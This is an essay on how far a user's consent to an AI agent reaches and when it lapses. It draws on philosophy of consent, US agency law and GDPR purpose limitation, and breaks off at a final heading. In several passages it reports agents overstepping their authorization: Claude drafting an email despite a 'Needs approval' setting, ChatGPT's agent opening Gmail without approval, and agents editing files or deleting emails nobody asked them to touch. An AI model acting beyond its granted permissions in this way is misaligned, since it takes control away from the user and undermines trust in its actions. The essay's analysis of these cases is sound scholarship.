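# Consent given to an AI agent: how far it reaches and when it ends

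## What a person permits when they say yes to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to take actions for a person, such as sending mail, paying for things or editing files. That person is called the principal. The agent needs the principal's consent before it may read their mail or spend their money. Consent here means an act by which the principal makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. People usually give it in one sentence or one click, and the agent may then take many steps based on it. Computer scientists studying how far this consent reaches and when it ends have begun to borrow answers from the ethics of consent, data protection law and the law of agency.

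Suppose that on 2 March Mara tells her agent to book her trip to a conference in Lisbon, from 14 to 17 April, for under €900. She gives it access to her mailbox, calendar and payment card. The agent finds the conference invitation in her mail, checks her calendar, and books a €420 flight and a €390 hotel. The total is €810, which is €90 under her limit.

Nobody would object so far, but the agent can still use her card and open her mailbox. May it spend €60 of what is left on a museum pass for her free afternoon, or read her mailbox in June to plan another trip? Other questions are harder. If the conference moves to Porto, does her consent still apply? May the agent give her card number to a hotel's own booking agent? If she writes "stop" while it is paying, what should it do?

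### How a yes reaches the agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a mail program or a payment service, and lets it choose which to use. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) define agents as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself over many steps. Older automation followed steps that a programmer had set in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. So Mara could not have approved every step on 2 March, because the agent had not chosen them all yet.

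*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) sorted 30 products into 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or a computer, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Some agents also have long-term memory, which carries information from one session (a continuous stretch of conversation or work with an agent) to the next. Such an agent can recall in June the passport number that Mara supplied in March. It can also recall things that are no longer true, and Tang and Saadé count outdated assumptions among the risks of memory.

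Mara's yes can take several routes. The plainest is a sentence in the conversation, like the one she typed on 2 March. Traditional software has exact rules about who may do what, while a sentence is ambiguous and depends on its context, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). She may also click on an approval prompt, a message asking her to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. Some clicks cover one action and others a whole session or longer. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex offer both, according to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

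A user can also give permission further in advance, through a setting. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, the user marks each permission as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Finally, a user can give permission by signing in to a service. When Mara connects her mailbox, she logs in with her mail provider and agrees to the access, and the provider issues a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a service within set limits. The usual standard for issuing tokens is OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as the primary way of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to tools. The draft still invites comment on how to handle authority that an agent exercises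 "on behalf of" someone, among other questions.

These ways of giving permission can conflict. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Claude created an email draft without asking them, although the relevant permission was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without approval, which ChatGPT needed in its ordinary chat mode. Companies change these products often, so the details may already be different.

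*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that software does not necessarily enforce an instruction given in words. If Mara's bank allows charges of up to €5,000, her "under €900" limit holds only as long as the agent follows it.

### Why the yes matters and what makes it valid

Consent changes what other people may do. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on the logic of consent, Hurd (2005) observes that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties every day. She calls it potentially "morally magical" because one person can give another a new permission by an act of will. Mara's agreement makes charging €420 to her card and searching her mail part of an ordinary service, when otherwise the charge would be theft and the search would invade her privacy.

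An AI agent can overstep what a person agreed to without harming anyone. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult who has not validly agreed, even to help her and even if other physicians recommend it, unless others are in severe danger. Zhang and colleagues take the same view of agents. They imagine Emily, who asks her agent to suggest emails she could delete and finds that it has already deleted a few promotions. She has lost nothing of value, but in their view the agent has damaged her trust and her sense of control, and at work she might have to answer for what it did. Even an overstep without consequences matters, because Emily had to check to know there were none, and she will have to check next time too.

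Consent is usually considered valid only if the person has received the relevant information (disclosure), has understood it (understanding), agrees without coercion or controlling pressure (voluntariness), and is capable of making the decision (competence). A small child who clicks "Allow" on a parent's laptop does not meet the competence condition. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* stresses that even a competent person who agrees voluntarily must also understand what she is authorizing.

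Disclosure and understanding cause most of the problems with consent to AI agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues note in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) that a single instruction to an agent can set off a long chain of dependent actions through outside tools. A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but nobody can list all of these actions at the start, so some must be left out. The law has three standards for what doctors must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would. A reasonable traveler, for example, would want to know that a fare is non-refundable, while Mara in particular might mind that a search for the conference invitation will go through messages from her doctor.

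As for understanding, Hurd discusses an American case from 1891, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* A woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants and held out her arm, not realizing that the doctor was about to vaccinate her. Hurd thinks the doctor had an excuse but not a justification, because he did something to her that she had not chosen, even though he was not to blame. Many people would say he was justified, since he had good reason to think she agreed.

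A hurried click on "Allow" looks a lot like that outstretched arm. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. These figures are self-reported and come from people who work with software, so the general public may well read the requests less carefully. If Hurd is right, an agent that acts on an unread prompt has at most an excuse, and the company that designed the prompt may not have one.

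The medical rule applies in full only to substantial interventions, so an agent should not need hospital-style consent to look up Mara's free dates. A plain sentence from her is enough. It seems reasonable to expect more before the agent sends her health records to an insurer.

### What the agent can do, what it may do and what Mara would welcome

Much confusion about agents comes from running these three things together.

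What an agent can do depends on its tools, tokens and skill. Mara's agent can read every message in her mailbox, though it needs only a few of them for the trip. Its authorization, meaning what she has permitted it to do, is narrower. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, uses this distinction. Zhang and colleagues also use it in their test environment, where they deliberately left forbidden actions possible, reasoning that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them.

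What a person permits depends on the request and the software access taken together. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and got extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. Neither agent necessarily broke a rule in the software, but each had access so that it could do a particular job. Access to a folder determines what an agent can do there, but does not by itself establish what the person permitted.

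What a person has permitted can be hard to separate from what she would welcome. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged whether an agent should go ahead in 156 short scenarios. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in the instruction. In one pair, for example, the same calendar edit followed either an order to move a meeting to 3 PM or a request to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. The share of votes for going ahead was 80.6% when the instruction asked for the action and 52.8% when it did not. Most of the students still favored acting in 8 of the 12 cases where the instruction did not ask for it. These results suggest that people often tolerate a helpful step nobody requested, although the study had only three judges and their own calendars were not at stake.

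The question of whether that makes the step permitted resembles the problem of presumed consent in medical ethics. When an unconscious patient needs emergency treatment, doctors may treat her on the assumption that she would have agreed. That is a guess, and several writers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call it a fiction to treat such a guess as actual consent. The guess is easiest to defend when there is no way to ask, but Mara can be reached with a single message.

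A deeper disagreement is whether consent is a state of mind or needs outward expression. Hurd holds that it is a state of mind, so someone who inwardly chooses another person's act is not wronged by it, even if she gave no sign, though the other person may still be culpable for taking the risk. The medical requirement, by contrast, seems to include some outward expression, which can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. The outward view is more workable for agents, because an agent can infer Mara's wishes only from what she has written, clicked and set. Even on Hurd's view, an agent that guesses her wishes correctly has mostly been lucky to avoid wronging her.

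### The museum pass and the June mailbox

The agent could buy the €60 pass and keep the total at €870, under Mara's €900 limit. She might be pleased, but it is doubtful that she has permitted it. She set the limit for getting to a conference and staying there, and that doesn't give the agent permission to spend what is left on other things. Someone could object that a trip includes what one does in the city, and that a human assistant who had worked for Mara for ten years would buy the pass. That may be true, but the assistant would be relying on ten years of seeing how Mara reacts.

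Asking Mara would take little effort, and Pochampally separates two reasons for an agent to ask. It may lack a fact, such as which of two identically named files the user means, or it may lack permission. Mara's agent knows the price, the date and the museum, so it lacks only permission. Another of his examples depends on whether the user can undo the action. An agent told to clean up generated files can reasonably move one to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is harder to justify. By the same reasoning, buying a refundable pass without asking could still be a mistake, though a smaller one than buying a non-refundable pass.

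In June, the agent can read Mara's mail as easily as it did in March if the token has not expired and nobody has cancelled it. Whether it still has her consent depends on how we interpret her yes. It could be standing consent, which holds for all later cases of the same kind until she withdraws it, or bounded consent, which holds only for a stated purpose, period or set of circumstances. If it is bounded, she gave access for the Lisbon trip, and the agent needs a new yes to plan another.

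Standing consent spares Mara repeated interruptions and lets the agent act while she is asleep or in a meeting. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Bounded consent keeps the agent close to what she had in mind when she agreed, and it limits the damage if she misjudged. In the same survey, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with a clearly bounded scope (the actions, objects, recipients, amounts, purposes and times that a consent covers). Only 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

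People can also combine the two. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studies durable rules about what an agent may spend, send, delete or read. Mara could write one that lets the agent search her mail only when she asks for a trip. That permission would last for years but still be limited to a purpose. Software causes trouble when it picks the standing reading for her. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules from a user's choice to allow or deny an action, with no way for the user to prevent or undo the update. Mara specified a city, four days and a price but did not mention June, so her request fits either reading.

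## Working out how far a yes reaches

Mara's instruction does not mention museums, so the agent cannot tell from her words alone whether it may buy the €60 pass. People who ask for a trip don't list the baggage fee, the city tax or the hotel's cancellation terms either, but most would expect the agent to deal with all of them. The hard part is explaining why Mara's yes covers the baggage fee but perhaps not the pass.

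People consent to an act under a description, which helps show how far their consent reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam. His consent doesn't cover the same touch for some other reason. Mara likewise agreed only to charges on her card for her trip to a conference. (Data protection law has a rule based on a similar idea, purpose limitation.) But "her trip to a conference" is vague, and it's unclear whether it covers the museum pass.

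### Authorizing broadly or narrowly

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization, which requires that a person understand, act voluntarily, and intentionally authorize someone to go ahead. Going along with a proposal is not enough. A child who submits to a spanking at school, for example, has not authorized it. Someone who authorizes an act uses her own right or power to give another person the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows.

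The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin. She is well informed and has expected for years to face this choice, but in her state the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has authorized the transplant, but her consent is not effective. The reverse happens when a patient signs a hospital's consent form without understanding what it is for.

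Mara's mailbox token is a case of effective consent. It is good evidence that she went through her mail provider's procedure, but it doesn't reliably show what she meant to authorize.

A person can authorize broadly, by setting general guidelines, or narrowly, by approving one carefully described procedure. Faden and Beauchamp even allow that a patient could autonomously leave every treatment decision to her doctor. Some people seem to think of consent in roughly this way. In a US survey they cite, one of the most popular explanations of informed consent was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best, and 21% of respondents said they had no understanding of the term. Mara may have authorized the agent to run her trip within €900, or only to buy a flight and a room. Either would be a genuine authorization, so we need something else to determine which one she gave.

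### Intention, communication or evidence

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks which principle determines the actions a person permits by consenting. Woodard, reviewing the book, gives the example of a summer house. If she lets a friend stay there while she is away, may the friend bring a partner, or a dog?

On what Dougherty calls the mental account, the friend may bring the dog if Woodard intends to release him from his duty not to. This view is attractive because consent is supposed to give people control over their own boundaries, and they have the most control if their intentions decide the matter. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend Hurd's view that consent is a state of mind, which underlies this account. The communication account also requires the friend to have understood Woodard's intention. Its supporters argue that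 otherwise she does not control what he does, because he is not acting on her consent.

Dougherty rejects both in favor of an evidential account, on which the public meaning of what someone said can override their private intention. Suppose a homeowner tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may bring the Labrador, even if the homeowner privately wanted no Labradors in the house.

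Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the full principle. At a given time, an action falls within the scope of a person's consent if and only if:

1. she gives consent at that time, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to this action by this receiver; and
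3. the evidence that the receiver would have after making the inquiries he ought to make also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence about what a yes covers is reliable if neither side could reasonably deny that it is relevant. It can include conventions, earlier exchanges and what the receiver of the consent knows about the giver's preferences. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the stakes, so an agent would need more to buy a non-refundable pass than to reserve a free ticket.

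The three accounts agree about the museum pass as long as Mara's thoughts match her words. They come apart when the two differ:

| Does her yes cover the pass? | Mental account | Communication account | Evidential account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara asks for the trip and has no thought of sightseeing | No | No | No, unless her habits or past messages support it |
| She asks for the trip and privately intends the agent to spend the rest on sights | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |
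| She adds "use what's left for my free afternoon", but privately means a boat tour and no museums | No | No | Yes |

The mental account has trouble with the baggage fee, because Mara had no more thought about the fee than about museums. To count the fee as covered by her consent, we have to assume she had some general intention, such as that the agent pay for whatever the journey requires. How far her consent reaches then depends on how general that intention was, which Mara may not know herself. Since an agent can learn about her intentions only through evidence, the evidential account is the most usable of the three as a guide to action.

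It is not entirely clear, though, what evidence is "available" to an agent with access to a whole mailbox. Woodard takes Dougherty to include evidence that the receiver has not noticed, while Ichikawa takes the term to mean the evidence the receiver has. Suppose Mara told a colleague last year that she buys a museum pass on every trip, and the agent has never opened that message. On Woodard's reading, the message bears on what the agent may do now. An agent that followed this reading would have a reason to read much more of her mail, and she might mind that more than the purchase of a museum pass she didn't want.

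Whether Mara's consent covers an action also depends on when the agent acts. The evidence may support a mailbox search in March, while the agent is looking for the invitation, but not in June, even if she has revoked nothing.

Both reviewers have objections. Ichikawa thinks Dougherty conflates whether someone consented with whether the other person checked properly. He imagines someone asking to use his back yard to meet some friends. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words. On Dougherty's principle he has not consented to the gathering, because her evidence is too weak. Ichikawa thinks he has consented and that she has a separate duty to make sure. If she doesn't check, she is reckless about his property rights but does not violate them. He also finds it strange that, on Dougherty's view, a doctor who is unsure what a patient with faltering English has agreed to could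 create the consent by learning more about how the patient speaks, while the patient does nothing.

Ichikawa seems right to separate the two questions. Mara's agent should ask her in either case, so the dispute matters mainly afterwards, when she has to decide whether the agent did something she had not permitted or was only careless about checking.

Woodard finds it odd that people should control whether they consent but not what their consent covers. She also objects, more practically, that the principle is very hard to apply. One has to work out which evidence a reasonable person must accept, what the conventions are and how bad a misunderstanding would be, and then weigh all of it. A language model can take in a lot of context, but two models might weigh it differently, and Mara could not easily tell in advance what hers would conclude.

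### What agency law counts as authority

Courts have long had to settle disputes of this kind, because people use others to buy, sell and sign for them. The standard American summary of the law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to act that way. Section 8.09 requires him to stay within that authority and follow her lawful instructions.

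Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent in law may do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives as he reasonably understands them. If he knows what she means by a phrase, he should go by that meaning. Otherwise he should interpret her as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty. A human assistant of ten years might therefore be entitled to buy the museum pass, because he may know that Mara has always meant the sights as well when she says "book my trip". A new AI agent has no such history, though one with long-term memory might acquire it.

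Lawyers distinguish express authority, which covers what the principal asked for, from implied authority, which covers incidental acts. In Open Casebook's example, a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense but may not sell a house. It is harder to tell whether an agent may accept contract terms. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. But in *Dye v. Tamko*, described in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), homeowners hired roofers to put on new shingles, and the roofers opened packages that displayed the manufacturer's terms. The court held that the homeowners had accepted those terms through their roofers.

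By analogy, Mara's agent may accept the hotel's cancellation terms, because she cannot have the room without them, but it cannot sign her up for a paid loyalty program offered on the same page. A €25 transfer from the airport would probably count as incidental. The museum pass is not a step toward attending a conference, so it falls outside her authorization on this test too, unless the way Mara talks shows that she meant to include it.

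The legal test is close to Dougherty's account. Both depend on what the receiver could reasonably conclude from the giver's behavior, so a dislike of museums that Mara kept to herself would not count under either.

A principal may have to pay for something she did not permit. Suppose Mara used a human travel agent and wrote to the hotel that he handles her bookings, and he then upgraded her to a suite against her instructions. He had no actual authority to do that. But if the hotel reasonably believed that he did, based on something Mara said or did, he had apparent authority and she owes the hotel the money. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends.

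### Powers that need an express grant

According to Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, an agent's authority generally covers all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes unless there are clear signs that she meant to limit it. US law is often stricter about a power of attorney, the formal document by which a person appoints someone to manage her affairs. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute that many states have adopted, the person appointed may not make gifts, change a beneficiary designation or delegate the authority unless the document expressly allows it, and general wording is not enough. These powers are easy to abuse, and misusing them can do great damage to the principal's property or to her plans for it.

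A general yes is also not enough to permit disloyal conduct. For example, under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can consent to her agent taking a benefit from a third party, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts. Her consent must also concern either a specific act or a type of act she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A travel agent who secretly took a commission from the hotel could not defend himself by saying that Mara had told him to handle everything.

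Designers of AI agents could borrow this structure. An agent could read ordinary requests generously but keep a short list of acts, such as giving money away or permanently deleting files, that it never treats as implied.

### "She would have agreed"

People often defend something they did without asking by saying that the other person would have agreed. The classic objection comes from Dworkin's *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had argued for two principles of justice because people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not justify making him sell it for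 $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin adds that "you would have agreed" is sometimes only a way of saying that a proposal is fair. If two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, throwing the hand in is sensible, and saying that both would have accepted that rule adds nothing of substance.

Dworkin makes an exception for an unconscious, bleeding man who would have accepted a transfusion. The man's will was inclined toward the transfusion when the doctor gave it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. This exception complicates using Dworkin to object to the museum pass, because if Mara would have said yes on the day the agent bought it, her will was inclined that way too.

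*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) gives a better explanation of what goes wrong. Enoch separates two reasons why consent matters. The first, which he calls nonalienation, is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. If doctors give blood to an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have refused it on religious grounds, they act against something central to who she is, so her hypothetical refusal counts. The second, sovereignty, is that some things are a person's own to decide. Enoch describes his daughter holding on to the salt at dinner out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if he insists on having the salt and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. In Enoch's view, hypothetical consent can answer the concern for nonalienation but not the one for sovereignty.

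The museum pass is like the salt, because Mara presumably has no deep commitments about museum passes, but it is her money. Enoch also mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Many people would likewise let someone use their credit card if asked, but would resent someone using it without asking.

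A good prediction of what Mara would say is still a reason to suggest the pass to her, and it can be evidence of what she originally meant. But like the presumed consent of an unconscious patient, it shows only that she would have agreed.

### "She approved it afterwards"

Suppose the agent buys the pass without asking, and Mara finds it in her mail and is pleased. Lawyers call this later approval ratification. Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines it as affirming a prior act so that it takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. The American Law Institute quotes that section in a note on a case about an unlawful advertising text. The court held that the defendants could not have ratified the message, because the company that sent it was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

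The principal must also know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Mara reads the receipt, sees that the pass is non-refundable and writes "good idea, keep it", she has ratified the purchase. She has not ratified it if the receipt is still unopened in her mailbox, and an agent should not treat her silence as approval.

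Mara's ratification settles whether the purchase binds her. Whether it makes the agent's conduct acceptable is much less clear, since section 2.01 concerns what an agent reasonably believes when it acts, and the agent had no good reason that day to think it had permission. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" as theory. The theory is awkward because the law backdates an authority that nobody had given. Outside the law, Mara's approval looks more like forgiveness, or simply pleasure at the result.

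Approving one pass also doesn't authorize the next. But if Mara keeps approving such purchases, a reasonable agent may read "book my trip" more broadly, because her approvals are evidence of what she means by it.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

All of this law was made for people and organizations. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent to agree to act for the principal, and section 3.05 lets "any person" be an agent. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In law, Mara's AI agent is therefore more like her phone than like a travel agent. It owes her no duty under section 8.09, and she cannot sue it for overstepping. On a strict reading, she could not ratify its purchase either, because no legal agent made it.

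Statutes on electronic commerce mostly take the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent", but defines it as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to act without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they did. The act lets a customer undo some of her own mistakes when dealing with a company's program, but it largely leaves mistakes by her own program to ordinary contract law.

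The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no legal force until a country enacts it, goes a little further. By default it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, but the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. This rule might well protect Mara if her agent ordered 400 museum passes, but it would not help her if the agent ordered one.

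Courts can hold a company to its software's statements without treating the software as a legal agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot that promised a customer a price the airline did not want to offer.

Scholars disagree about how much of agency law is worth keeping for AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to use $100,000 to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether such an order has implicit limits, and when the agent should come back for consent. Kolt finds that agency law and the economics of delegation identify the problems well: the user knows less than the agent does, the agent has discretion, and its loyalty is uncertain. But he thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on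 software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions people cannot interpret, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They use it instead to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look to software engineering for the means. Much of their case rests on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A service can reject any request that its interface does not allow, which they consider arguably stronger than the ways the law disciplines a human agent. They also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty and to avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science.

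Interfaces are good for enforcing hard limits. A payment service could refuse any charge that took Mara's total above €900, but it could not easily catch the museum pass, which costs less than what is left of her budget and looks like any other purchase in Lisbon. To catch that, the agent still has to interpret her request. Section 2.02 sensibly specifies how, though no court could hold the agent to it. Another proposal from Desai and Riedl fits this case better. They want agents to explain what they are about to do, early enough for the user to prevent it. Mara could then reject the pass before the agent paid for it.

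## Tying consent to a purpose

Under agency law, a legal agent works out what he may do from the principal's words and goals. European data protection law instead requires an organization that collects personal data to state its purpose up front, and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible one. This rule, called purpose limitation, is probably the most developed legal counterpart of bounded consent. It bears directly on whether the agent may use Mara's mailbox in June, but much less on the museum pass, because it governs the use of personal data and not what an agent buys.

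### What the rule requires

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything in a mailbox.

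The duty falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. For Mara's agent, that is most likely the company that runs it, but it may be hard to tell. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent can combine a model, plug-ins, a memory and sub-agents from different suppliers, while existing laws assign duties to roles that do not neatly match these suppliers.

*Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), illustrates the rule well. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed the data of around 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian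 regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

The Court held that a controller must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, and must state them clearly. Copying data into a new database counts as further processing, so it has to be compatible with the original purpose. Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. The Court thought testing and repair were closely enough related to those contracts, since errors in the database could disrupt the service customers were paying for, but it left the final decision to the Hungarian court.

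Keeping the copy fell under a separate rule, storage limitation, which lets a controller keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose requires. Digi said it had left the database in place by oversight, but the Court considered that irrelevant. Processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful simply because its purpose has been served.

Like Digi's test database, an agent's long-term memory holds a second copy of information from elsewhere. Storing Mara's flight number there in March to plan her transfer from the airport seems acceptable, but keeping her passport number for months after the trip without a stated reason seems problematic, even if nobody ever looks at it.

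### Three uses of one mailbox

Suppose the agent reads the airline's confirmation emails in Mara's mailbox for her flight details. After the trip, it uses the same emails to draft an expense report without being asked. Later, the company that runs the agent uses them to profile her spending so it can choose which offers to show her.

The first use needs no test, because it serves the purpose for which the agent opened the mailbox. The question of compatibility arises only when the purposes differ. For the other two uses, the European Union lists five factors in Article 6(4) and leaves the list open. Here is how they seem to come out:

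| Factor | Expense report | Spending profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Close, since the report accounts for the same trip | Weak, since the trip is only a source of facts about her |
| Context, including Mara's relationship with the company | She wanted help with a work trip, and assistants often do the paperwork | She wanted help with a trip and had no reason to expect market research |
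| Nature of the data | Fares, dates and a hotel bill | Receipts that may reveal an illness or a religion once someone combines them |
| Possible consequences for Mara | A draft that she can correct or delete | Offers aimed at her weak spots, or a leak of the whole profile |
| Safeguards | The agent uses only receipts from this trip and shows the draft to nobody else | Encryption protects her from outsiders but not from the company's own use |

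The expense report is probably compatible with the original purpose, and the profile almost certainly is not. In *Digi*, the Court said the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new use, and that they keep the new use within people's legitimate expectations. The legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* notes that the Court applied the same test in a 2023 case, *Norra Stockholm Bygg*. Repairing Digi's database served the customers' contracts, and the expense report likewise serves Mara's trip, but the profile mainly serves the company.

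Small changes to the facts can alter the result. If the agent sends the report to Mara's employer instead of leaving it as a draft, a mistake could make her look dishonest, so the consequences weigh more heavily. If the profile exists only to help her keep to a budget, her relationship with the company favors allowing it, although the data are just as revealing. The GDPR does not say how much each factor counts, and careful lawyers could disagree about the budgeting example.

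A lot also depends on how the company describes the original purpose. If it was "handling Mara's travel", the expense report arguably falls within it and needs no test. Digi similarly argued that its test database served only to keep subscribers' data accessible until the errors were fixed, which would have made the new purpose identical to the old one. The Court instead relied on the Hungarian court's account that Digi had created the database to run tests and correct errors. So a company probably cannot avoid the test by describing its purpose more broadly afterwards.

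Reusing the March messages is further processing, but opening the mailbox in June to read new ones looks more like a fresh collection. That collection would need its own purpose at the time, however similar the two trips are. If Mara asks for the new trip, her request supplies that purpose, but without a request it is hard to see what the purpose would be.

### When the company relies on consent

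The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and consent is one of them. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the person agreed, and the person may withdraw consent at any time. Under the recitals, which explain the articles, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Recital 43 presumes that consent is not free if people cannot agree separately to different operations where separate consent would be appropriate.

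The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a retailer that asks once for consent to both send marketing emails and share customers' details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because customers could not accept one purpose and refuse the other. A company also may not make its service depend on consent to something the service does not need. For instance, a photo-editing app cannot require users to consent to location tracking for advertising.

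One consent can cover many operations if they all serve the same purpose, so Mara would not have to approve each search of her mail for the Lisbon trip. But a single click on "Allow" could not validly cover the trip, advertising and the training of new models. The purpose also has to be reasonably precise. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary published in May, gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague.

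The EDPB wants these conditions to prevent function creep, in which an organization gradually widens the purposes for which it uses people's data after they have agreed. In one of its examples, a cable TV network has its subscribers' consent to use their viewing habits to suggest films. When it later decides to let other companies use those habits to target advertisements, it needs new consent. The case of Mara's spending profile is much the same.

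The expense report is less clear. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller relying on consent must seek additional consent for another purpose, despite the provisions on compatibility, unless another legal basis fits better. Under Recital 50, a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. These positions are hard to reconcile. Neither a recital nor an EDPB guideline is binding law, but the EDPB's view seems closer to what people think they are doing when they consent to one particular thing. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later added its own article on compatible purposes, Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

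### What Mara's instruction does in law

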